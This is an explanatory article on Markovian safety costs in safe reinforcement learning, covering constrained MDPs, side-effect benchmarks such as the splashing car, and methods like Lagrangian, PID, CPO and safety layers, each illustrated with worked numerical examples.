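# Markovian safety costs in reinforcement learning and the side-effect benchmarks that test them

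## What a Markovian safety cost is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximise the total. Safe reinforcement learning also aims to limit the harm the agent does while pursuing its goal, which the reward leaves out. Most work in the field represents this harm with a second number, a cost, which the designer assigns to taking a given action in a given state of the world. The cost is *Markovian* when it depends only on the current state and action, regardless of what happened earlier. For example, a car has a Markovian cost if it incurs a fixed cost each time it splashes a pedestrian. If its owner tolerates the occasional splash and objects only to a habit of splashing, the harm depends on earlier splashes, so a fixed cost per splash misdescribes it.

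### The decision process and the cost

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following the policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and the policy's expected return is the average discounted sum of rewards over such trajectories:

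$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps all of this and adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a cost limit $d$. The expected total cost has the same form as the expected return, and the agent must solve

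$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Each kind of harm gets its own cost function and limit. Mathematically, a cost function has the same form as a reward function. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies may do.

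This formulation is still the common starting point. *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a method for learning safe policies from stored experience, defines its problem with the same $c(s,a)$ and $d$. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the discount and limits the total cost over an episode of fixed length. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), the cost is 1 whenever a safety violation occurs. Without a discount, the total cost is then the number of violations, and the limit allows at most $d$ violations per episode on average.

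A CMDP limits the expected cost over many episodes, so it does not prohibit individual violations, as the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out for a controller that must keep a temperature below a maximum. Suppose the limit is an average of one violation per run. A controller that overheats once in every run satisfies it, and so does one that overheats 100 times in one run out of every 100 and never in the others. A designer who cares about this difference can replace the expectation with a risk measure, an option that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes. Over the worst 1% of runs, the first controller averages one violation and the second averages 100.

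### Side effects that the model leaves out

Research on side effects starts with the case in which nobody has specified the cost that a CMDP requires. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines a negative side effect (NSE) as an undesired effect that the agent's model leaves out and that occurs in addition to the effects the designer intended. The paper assumes a function $N(\zeta, E)$ that gives the probability of the side effect when the agent follows trajectory $\zeta$ in environment $E$. The agent may not know this function. The side effect is Markovian if an observer sees it immediately after one action in one state, so that $\zeta$ contains just one state-action pair.

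The splashing car comes from an earlier overview in this line of work, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021). The designers of this hypothetical autonomous vehicle tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but on the road it does not slow down for puddles and drenches people on the pavement. Driving fast through a puddle is the best way to save time on its task, and its model contains no information about the undesirability of splashing people.

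The 2022 definitions separate the occurrence of a side effect from its penalty, the number assigned to it. The penalty depends on how much the user tolerates, so two users may assign different penalties to the same side effect. In their driving experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the penalty for driving fast through a puddle at 5 when nobody is nearby and 10 when pedestrians are.

They also distinguish avoidable from unavoidable side effects. An NSE is avoidable if some policy completes the task with $N = 0$ on every trajectory it can produce, and unavoidable otherwise. The 2021 overview gives the example of a destination that the car can reach only by roads with puddles. Whether splashing is then unavoidable also depends on what the car can do. In the 2022 driving experiments, the car can always slow down, so the domain contains no unavoidable side effects.

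Saisubramanian and colleagues deal only with side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, that always follow the action that causes them, and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task. For example, their work covers getting a pedestrian wet but not injuring one. This restriction is easy to forget when their results appear next to those of safe reinforcement learning in general.

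### When the harm depends on history

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) give two versions of the puddle example in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. In the Markovian version, every fast drive through a puddle is a side effect, mild if nobody is near and severe if pedestrians are. In the non-Markovian version, driving fast through puddles with nobody near is a mild side effect only when it takes up more than 25% of the trajectory's length.

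No per-step cost can reproduce the 25% rule. On a 12-step trip, a car that drives fast through puddles on three steps is at exactly 25% and has done no harm, so the costs of those three steps must add up to 0. Since costs can't be negative, each must be 0. A car that drives fast through puddles on four steps has caused the side effect and should get a total cost of, say, 5, but four costs of 0 add up to 0. The length of the trip also matters. Four puddle steps out of 16 are harmless, so whether the fourth does any harm can depend on how much dry road the car drives on afterwards.

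Whether a harm is Markovian depends on what the state records. A car needs only position, speed, puddles and pedestrians to navigate, so a state that records these is Markovian for navigation. It is not Markovian for a harm that depends on how often the car has already driven fast through a puddle, because the state doesn't record that history. A designer can make the harm Markovian by adding memory to the state.

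A simpler rule to start with is that harm begins with the fourth fast drive through a puddle. The designer adds a counter with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more", and assigns a cost of 5 to the action that moves the counter from 3 to 4. The cost is again a function of the current state and action, but the state space is larger. If the puddles and pedestrians stay where they are, a 15 × 15 grid with two speeds has 450 states without the counter and 2,250 with it.

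The 25% rule requires more states, because each state must now include both the number of fast puddle steps and the total number of steps so far. For trips of up to 40 steps there are 861 such pairs, which makes up to 387,450 states. A designer could instead keep a single tally that goes up by 3 for every fast puddle step and down by 1 for every other step. The car is penalized if the tally is above zero on arrival, which happens exactly when it has exceeded 25%. The tally takes 158 possible values, so the total drops to 71,100 states, still 158 times the original. Each further harm that depends on its own history multiplies the number of states again. For example, three independent five-value counters multiply it by 125.

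Srivastava and colleagues warn that such an expansion can make planning for the main task intractable. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, add that changing the state representation may introduce new risks and require extensive data collection and evaluation. A more basic obstacle is that the tally works only if the designer knows the threshold is 25%, and even the plain counter works only if the designer knows to count puddles. A designer who discovers a side effect only after deployment did not know these things when choosing the state.

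Omitting information about the present from the agent's state has a similar effect to omitting information about the past. If the state does not record whether there is a puddle, the same recorded state and action will sometimes produce a splash and sometimes not. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that feedback on the same state-action pair can then conflict and the side effect may be non-Markovian for this representation.

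### Three ways to use a cost

An agent that knows its Markovian safety cost still has to weigh that cost against the task. Methods in the literature set a limit on the cost, subtract a weighted penalty from the reward, or rank one objective above the other.

Suppose a car has three routes to its goal. The short route takes 10 steps and goes through a puddle at speed beside pedestrians, for a penalty of 10. The middle route takes 12 steps and goes through a puddle with nobody nearby, for a penalty of 5. The dry route takes 15 steps and has no penalty. The trips are short, so there is no discount. Each of the last three columns shows the number of steps plus the weighted penalty, and the car picks the route with the lowest total in that column.

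| Route | Steps | Penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10 | **11** | 15 | 20 |
| Middle | 12 | 5 | 12.5 | **14.5** | 17 |
| Dry | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | **15** |

With a cost limit of 5, the short route's harm exceeds the limit, so the car takes the middle route, which is the faster of the remaining two at 12 steps.

If the limit is 2.5 and the car must use one route for all its trips, only the dry route qualifies, at 15 steps. But the limit applies to the expected cost, so the car can do better by mixing routes. The best policy chooses between the middle and dry routes with equal probability, which averages 13.5 steps and a penalty of exactly 2.5. Taking the short route a quarter of the time and the dry route otherwise also meets the limit, but averages 13.75 steps.

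In CMDPs generally, an optimal policy may have to randomise, although rarely by much. For long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ constraints, randomising in at most $K$ states is enough. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for discounted totals, where with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises, just as the car has one limit and needs one extra action at one fork.

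The coin toss satisfies the constraint, but it may not be a safe policy, since the car incurs a penalty of 5, twice the limit, on half of its trips. The right choice at the fork can even depend on trips that never go near it. If half of all trips start on a street with no puddles and incur no penalty, the car can take the middle route on every remaining trip and the overall average is still 2.5. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) lists among the drawbacks of CMDPs that the best fixed policy may depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one policy that is best from every state.

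**A weighted penalty.** With a weight of 0.1 the car takes the short route, with 0.5 the middle one and with 1 the dry one. The switches come at 0.4 and 0.6, so the middle route wins only in a narrow band. At exactly 0.6 the middle and the dry route tie at 15, as does every mixture of the two. No weight singles out the coin toss that a limit of 2.5 calls for. (A Lagrange multiplier is a weight of this sort, which an algorithm raises while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not.)

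**Priority with slack.** The lexicographic method (LMDP) optimises the task first, then reduces side effects as far as the slack allows. The slack is the loss in task performance that the user accepts. The fastest route takes 10 steps. A slack of 3 allows routes of up to 13 steps, so the car takes the middle route, which does less harm than the fastest. A slack of 5 allows all three routes, and the car takes the dry one. If the slack applies to the average and the car may randomise, it can do slightly better with a slack of 3 by taking the middle route two-thirds of the time and the dry route one-third of the time, which averages 13 steps and a penalty of about 3.3. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a planner that instead divides the slack across individual decisions.

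They prefer priority to weights partly because the task comes first in their setting, and partly because weights are hard to tune and may give no guarantee about the task. They also object that a weight has to convert between different units, since the task may be measured in minutes and the side effect in the cost of cleaning a rug. Multiplying all the penalties in the table by ten makes a weight of 0.5 pick the dry route and a limit of 5 rule out the middle one, but a slack of 3 steps still picks the middle route. Users can also judge for themselves what three extra steps are worth.

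Slack also has a weakness, which Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. The method will use all the slack if necessary, however small the gain. If the middle route had a penalty of 0.1, a slack of 5 would still send the car three steps further to avoid it, but a weight of 0.5 would not.

The methods also differ when the side effect is unavoidable. If the dry road is closed, no route meets a limit below 5, so the CMDP with such a limit has no solution, but using a weight or a slack still yields a route.

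Shakerinava and colleagues reverse the priority, putting safety first and the task second, with no slack. Their car would take the dry route whether it took 15 steps or 1,000. A limit of zero gives the same result whenever a harmless route exists. In their comparison, an agent can take any path across a plane that contains an unsafe region. Safety-first planning goes around the region, while a weighted penalty produces a shorter path that cuts through it. Unlike a CMDP, a strict ranking always has an optimal policy that needs no randomising and is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a strict ranking suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, which may be uncommon in practice. Putting the task first with some slack seems more natural for a splash but would be indefensible for a collision. The 2021 overview says that the task-first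 method does not suit safety-critical harm.

### Two assumptions

Low and colleagues identify two assumptions in the CMDP formulation, and the arithmetic of the three routes depends on both.

One assumption is that the cost is known. In the example, a designer assigned a cost of 10 to a splash near pedestrians and 5 to a splash with nobody near. At a weight of 0.2, the car takes the short route, but it would take the middle route if a splash near pedestrians cost 20. Low and colleagues object that designers have no clear way to choose such numbers, and they ask people only to label trajectories as, for example, mild, severe or free of side effects.

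The other assumption is that harm adds up step by step. This makes splashing through two puddles with nobody near exactly as bad as splashing through one near pedestrians, and the tenth splash of a trip as bad as the first. The 25% rule violates this assumption.

A method can drop the assumption that the penalty is given in advance and still assume that it is Markovian. In Saisubramanian et al., the agent learns the penalty from feedback, but each penalty applies to a single state-action pair. They state that their approach cannot handle a trajectory's penalty if it can't be broken down into penalties for single pairs. Srivastava et al. and Low et al. drop both assumptions and learn from labelled trajectories which whole sequences of actions are harmful.

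## How constrained reinforcement learning uses a known cost

Suppose a designer has supplied the cost function $c(s,a)$ and the limit $d$, and the harm really does add up step by step. If the designer also knows the transition probabilities and can list every state, linear programming solves the CMDP exactly. (Linear programming is the standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.) The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted count of how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the program is

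$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d.$$

Another equation for each state balances visits to that state against arrivals there. In each state, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $x(s,a)$.

This method can't handle most robots. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) experiment with a simulated humanoid whose state has 102 numbers and whose action has 10. Its policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights $\theta$, and the learning algorithm has no access to the transition probabilities. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while, measures the reward and the cost, adjusts the weights and repeats. A physical robot would do real damage during training, so the intermediate policies matter as well as the final one.

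### Lagrangian methods

The Lagrangian method puts a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, on cost above the limit:

$$L(\lambda, \theta) = J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

To see why this helps, imagine an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks the price that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise the price forever and push $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy stays below the limit, a positive price would only pay the agent for its unused budget, so the opponent picks 0 and $L$ equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy that meets the limit. Algorithms reverse the order and solve

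$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\theta\, L(\lambda, \theta),$$

because once the price is fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the example of the car with three routes and a limit of 2.5, reversing the order leaves the answer unchanged. The car's return is minus the number of steps. At a price of 0.6, the dry route scores $-15 + 0.6 \times 2.5 = -13.5$, and the middle route ties with it. At every other price, some route scores higher than −13.5, so 0.6 is the price that minimises the best score. That minimum equals the return of the coin toss between these two routes.

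However, a car that always takes the best route under the current penalty per unit of cost never tosses the coin. Suppose the penalty is 0.59 and changes by 0.01 for each unit of cost above or below the limit. The car takes the middle route and exceeds the limit by 2.5, so the penalty rises to 0.615. The dry route is now best, and it puts the car 2.5 under the limit, so the penalty falls back to 0.59. The two routes alternate indefinitely. On average they match the coin toss, but half of the policies exceed the limit.

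Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the min-max problem into a practical algorithm. The agent learns from the penalised reward $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, and two updates run side by side:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L(\lambda_k, \theta_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda (J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) - d)\bigr).$$

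With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.01, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by $0.01 \times (40 - 25) = 0.15$, for example from 1 to 1.15. For an action with a reward of 2.2 and a cost of 2, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost then falls from 0.2 to −0.1. If the next measured cost is 20, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05.

Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges almost surely to a policy that meets the limit, under two conditions that are hard to check. First, the step size of the multiplier must shrink relative to that of the policy, so that the policy can adapt to the current multiplier. Second, any policy at which gradient descent on the discounted cost alone could get stuck must already satisfy the constraint. Even then, the final policy may be only locally optimal, and the theorem does not guarantee that policies earlier in training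 meet the limit.

The method needs less tuning than a fixed weight. Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. On the robot called HalfCheetah, a fixed weight of 0.00001 left the torque at 40.8%, while a weight of 0.1 reduced it to 13.87% but left the robot with almost no reward. With the adaptive weight, torque ended at 26.7%, slightly over the limit, and the robot earned about half the reward of an unconstrained agent. Achiam and colleagues found an even narrower gap between too small a weight and too large a one in a task where a four-legged robot must run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. With a weight of 1, the robot behaved as if there were no cost, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

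In the torque experiments, the adaptive penalty weight did badly on the walking robot Walker2d. Without any penalty, the robot already met the limit, with torque at 24.6% and a reward of 3,364. With the adaptive weight, it ended with torque at 25.2% and a reward of 592. Tessler and colleagues do not diagnose the failure, but a weight that rises early in training, when the robot moves clumsily, may steer it towards a poor gait that it doesn't later abandon.

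### Why the price oscillates

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it responds late. In a made-up example, an agent has a cost limit of 25 and an initial cost of 40. When the multiplier is 1, the effects of reward and cost on the agent balance, and the cost stays constant. Each 0.1 above 1 lowers the cost by 2.5 per update, and each 0.1 below 1 raises it by 2.5. The multiplier starts at 1, and the step size is 0.01. The first row of the table shows the cost under the standard update.

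| Number of updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, standard update | 40 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 9.7 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 40.5 |
| Cost, with a proportional term | 40 | 22.2 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 25.3 |

After three updates the cost is 22, already below the limit, but the Lagrange multiplier has built up to almost 1.3 and has barely begun to fall. The cost therefore keeps dropping until it reaches 9.7. The multiplier keeps falling for so long that it undershoots, and after 12 updates the agent is back where it started.

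Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and a badly tuned one produces just such a cycle, with the control signal a quarter of a period behind the error. The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the present error and a derivative term for its rate of change. Their multiplier is

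$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})\bigr),$$

where $\Delta_k = J_{C,k} - d$ is the present excess and $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the accumulated one. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to 0 gives back the standard method.

The second row of the table adds a proportional term with $K_P = 0.02$. An excess of 15 immediately adds 0.30 to the Lagrange multiplier, so its first value is 1.45 instead of 1.15. The extra 0.30 disappears as soon as the excess does, so it doesn't keep pushing the cost down afterward. The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, the other terms lower the multiplier, but a $K_D$ of 0.01 adds 0.1 to it. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows a recovery.

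Stooke and colleagues derive the damping from an older result by Platt and Barr. When an algorithm minimises a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$ by continuously adjusting both $x$ and the multiplier, $x$ obeys

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x) \nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g,$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ as the friction. The proportional term adds $\beta \nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$, where $\beta$ is its strength, and this extra friction acts in the direction in which the constraint changes fastest. The solutions of the problem stay the same, because the added terms vanish at rest.

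Raising the standard method's step size can also suppress the oscillation, but in experiments by Stooke and colleagues this made the Lagrange multiplier jump between extremes, and the agent earned less reward. The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward and cost, so a designer who multiplies all rewards by ten has to rescale all the controller's settings. Stooke and colleagues propose scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. These methods don't guarantee that policies stay within the cost limit during training. Damping makes violations smaller and shorter, by an amount that depends on the tuning.

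Two algorithms from 2026 start from the same weakness. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object that a standard multiplier pushes equally hard wherever the policy is, although the same change to the weights may alter the cost a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. They begin with the smallest change to the weights that would bring the policy back to the limit if the cost were linear. With $g$ as the excess over the limit, that change is

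$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g.$$

Since gradient estimates are noisy, they aim for only a fraction $\alpha$ of this correction, and they build it into the training objective instead of applying it directly. The effect is to replace the multiplier $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha \max(0, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the excess is 15 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the gradient has length 5, the addition is 0.3, and if it has length 10, the addition is 0.075. In both cases a full step along the correction would cut the predicted excess in half. In effect this is a proportional term whose gain adapts to the steepness of the cost. It vanishes when the policy meets the limit, so Belouadah and colleagues can prove that the constrained problem keeps the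 same first-order solutions.

Once the policy returns to safety, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the updates again and the policy drifts back over the cost limit. *SGPC* addresses this by training the policy towards safer actions. For each action the agent proposes during training, the algorithm tries small random changes and picks the one that minimises the size of the change, multiplied by a weight, plus any predicted cost above the limit. Suppose the predicted cost is 31, the limit is 25 and the weight is 10. Leaving the action unchanged scores 6. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the predicted cost to 27 scores $2 + 2 = 4$, and a change of size 0.5 that lowers it to 24 scores 5. The algorithm picks the change of 0.2, although the predicted cost is still over the limit, and trains the policy towards the changed action. The agent still executes its original actions, so this improves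 what it learns but doesn't protect it during training. The predictions come from a learned estimate of future cost, so the guidance is only as good as that estimate.

### Constrained policy optimisation

The constrained policy optimisation (CPO) algorithm of Achiam and colleagues checks the cost limit before each update and allows only small changes to the policy, for which its predictions are reasonably accurate.

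The predictions use advantages. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much more return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ is the same for cost. CPO chooses the next policy by solving

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

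The expectations take actions from the new policy but states from the current one, so the algorithm can estimate them from runs it has already made. This introduces an error, since a new policy also leads to new states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the estimates have the correct value and gradient at the current policy. The error grows with the distance between the two policies, which the last condition limits by keeping the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, below $\delta$. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

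For a neural network even this problem is too expensive, so CPO simplifies it again. Write $x$ for the change in the weights, $u$ and $w$ for the gradients of return and cost, $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess and $H$ for the curvature of the divergence. The problem becomes

$$\max_x\ u^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + w^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

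Suppose a policy has two weights, the trust region is a circle of radius 1, the return gradient is $u = (4, 3)$ and the cost gradient is $w = (10, 0)$. The cost limit is 25 and the current cost is 21. Without the constraint, the best step is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which raises the return by 5 and the cost by 8, to 29. To stay within the limit, the first weight can grow by at most 0.4. CPO therefore takes the step $(0.4, 0.92)$, which raises the return by about 4.35 and brings the cost to exactly 25. Halving the unconstrained step would also keep the cost within the limit, but would raise the return by only 2.5.

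Now suppose the cost is 40. Getting back to 25 would take a change of −1.5 in the first weight, which lies outside the circle, so the problem has no solution. In this case CPO ignores the reward and takes the largest step the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{w^\top H^{-1} w}}\; H^{-1} w.$$

Here that is the step $(-1, 0)$, with a predicted cost of 30. If the gradients stay the same, the next update has a solution again, $(-0.5, 0.87)$, which lowers the cost to 25 and slightly increases the return. CPO also tests the estimates for each proposed step on its data and shortens the step if they violate the conditions.

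CPO also has a multiplier, but it computes a new one at every update from the current gradients. In the circle task, the comparison algorithm, which used a standard multiplier, kept its cost roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 avoided such violations in simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the return. CPO's cost stayed near the limit throughout. Later comparisons on Safety Gym were less favourable to CPO, and Stooke and colleagues cite them as evidence that simple Lagrangian methods perform as well or better.

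Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing near-satisfaction of the constraint at every update. Their theorem bounds the cost of the next policy by

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the second term is 140. If the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so for these values the theorem rules out nothing. The bound also assumes an exact solution of the update, while the implementation works with linearised estimates from samples. Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin for this reason. They charge the agent extra for the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which almost completely made up for the approximation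 errors in their tests. CPO's good behaviour during training is thus mainly an experimental finding.

### Correcting one action at a time

Some requirements apply at every step rather than to a total or an average. A drone, for example, should always keep its distance from the wall. To meet such requirements, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a safety layer between the policy and the environment. The layer replaces the policy's proposed action $a_0$ with the nearest action that it predicts to be safe.

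The prediction is linear in the action. If $z(s)$ is a safety signal, such as closeness to the wall, the layer assumes that its next value will be $z(s) + v(s)^\top a$, where a neural network has learned the vector $v(s)$ from earlier data. It then looks for the action closest to $a_0$ for which the predicted signal does not exceed the maximum $z_{\max}$. This problem has a solution in closed form:

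$$a^* = a_0 - \lambda^* v(s), \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{z(s) + v(s)^\top a_0 - z_{\max}}{v(s)^\top v(s)}\right).$$

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the maximum is 1, $v(s) = (0.6, 0.2)$ and the policy proposes $(0.5, 0.5)$. The predicted signal is $0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2$, which exceeds the maximum by 0.2. Since $v^\top v = 0.4$, the multiplier is $0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5$, and the layer subtracts $(0.3, 0.1)$. The agent then executes $(0.2, 0.4)$, which lowers the predicted signal to 1. Belouadah and colleagues use the same formula for the smallest correction, but apply it to the network's weights instead of the action. When there are several safety signals, the layer corrects only for the one with the largest multiplier, which is exact if at most one constraint is active at a time.

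The layer works from the first episode and stays on after training. In a task where a spaceship flies through a corridor, Dalal and colleagues coloured the ship red in proportion to the correction, and the red appeared less often as the policy itself learned to avoid the walls. Safety depends on the accuracy of the linear model, which predicts only one step ahead. If a ship approaches the wall too fast to stop within one step, correcting its next action cannot prevent a crash. The layer also needs data about the system before the agent starts learning, which is why Tessler and colleagues classify it as a method that requires prior knowledge. It cannot allocate a cost budget, such as a total of 25, across an episode.

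### Staying within the limit from the first episode

A Lyapunov function can turn a budget for the whole run into a test for each state. The term comes from control theory, where engineers use such functions to prove stability. Suppose a car already has a safe policy with an expected cost of 15 on a 20-step trip, and the limit is 25. The spare 10 units amount to 0.5 per step. Let $L(s)$ be the cost that the safe policy would still incur from $s$ onwards, plus 0.5 for each remaining step, so that $L$ is 25 at the start and 0 at the end. A new policy passes the test if in every state

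$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(s,a) + L(s')\bigr] \le L(s).$$

This condition means that the cost the car incurs now, plus what it reserves for the rest of the trip, never exceeds the amount currently in reserve. Adding up the inequality over the trip gives an expected total cost of at most $L(s_0) = 25$. The car can improve its route in any way that meets the condition, and the improved policy then replaces the previous safe policy.

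Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to neural networks in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. They combine a projection of the weights, as in CPO, with corrections to single actions, as in the safety layer. If $L$ is known exactly, every policy during training meets the limit. In practice the algorithm has to estimate $L$, so the guarantee is approximate. Stooke and colleagues judge that the approach has mixed gains over Lagrangian methods and is laborious to implement.

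*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) instead assumes that a small set of features determines the cost and that the designer knows exactly how those features change. The algorithm can then compute a policy's expected cost before trying it, and has to learn only the rest of the environment from experience. If this assumption holds, every policy it runs satisfies the limit on expected cost, during training and afterwards. The assumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot whose only costs come from entering marked zones on a known map, but not for a robot that is still learning how its legs work.

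Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the case of unknown dynamics. They count CPO among the algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. This contradicts Achiam and colleagues' description of CPO but is consistent with the looseness of its bound. Their algorithm maintains a set of plausible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost meets a slightly tightened limit under every model. If one of the models is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality. As the agent gathers data, the models become more alike, so the algorithm can accept less conservative policies. Another constraint forces the agent to visit situations about which the models are still uncertain.

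The theory shows how many models this takes. To have one of them within a distance $\zeta$ of the truth with probability $1 - \delta$, the algorithm needs

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\bigl(1 - \exp(-n(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)))\bigr)}$$

samples, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds how far the truth can differ from the designer's initial model and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B = 1$, $\phi(\zeta) = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one state variable requires 35 samples and four require about 66,000. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case figure and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers. It also requires at least one initial policy that is safe, with a margin, under every model the designer considers possible. Without any such knowledge, they note, nobody can certify even the first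 action as safe.

### Limits on more than the average

Every method that limits a total cost, including those whose limits hold from the first episode, limits its expected value. The overheating controller that failed 100 times in one run out of every 100 would satisfy any of these limits. In experiments too, some runs have had costs far above the average. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car with an average-cost limit of 25. Its average cost was 24.4, but 36% of its runs exceeded 25, and those runs had an average cost of 46. *Saute RL* (2022) reports a similar spread for the PID Lagrangian method on a car task during training. The average cost was 13.72, but one run in ten had a cost of at least 48 and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83.

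The CMDP's limit on average cost is suitable for some harms. For example, a delivery company that pays for every scratched parcel cares about the yearly total, however the scratches are spread over the days. An average limit is inadequate for harms that get worse as they accumulate within a run, such as heat in a reactor, and for people who have to live through a single bad run.

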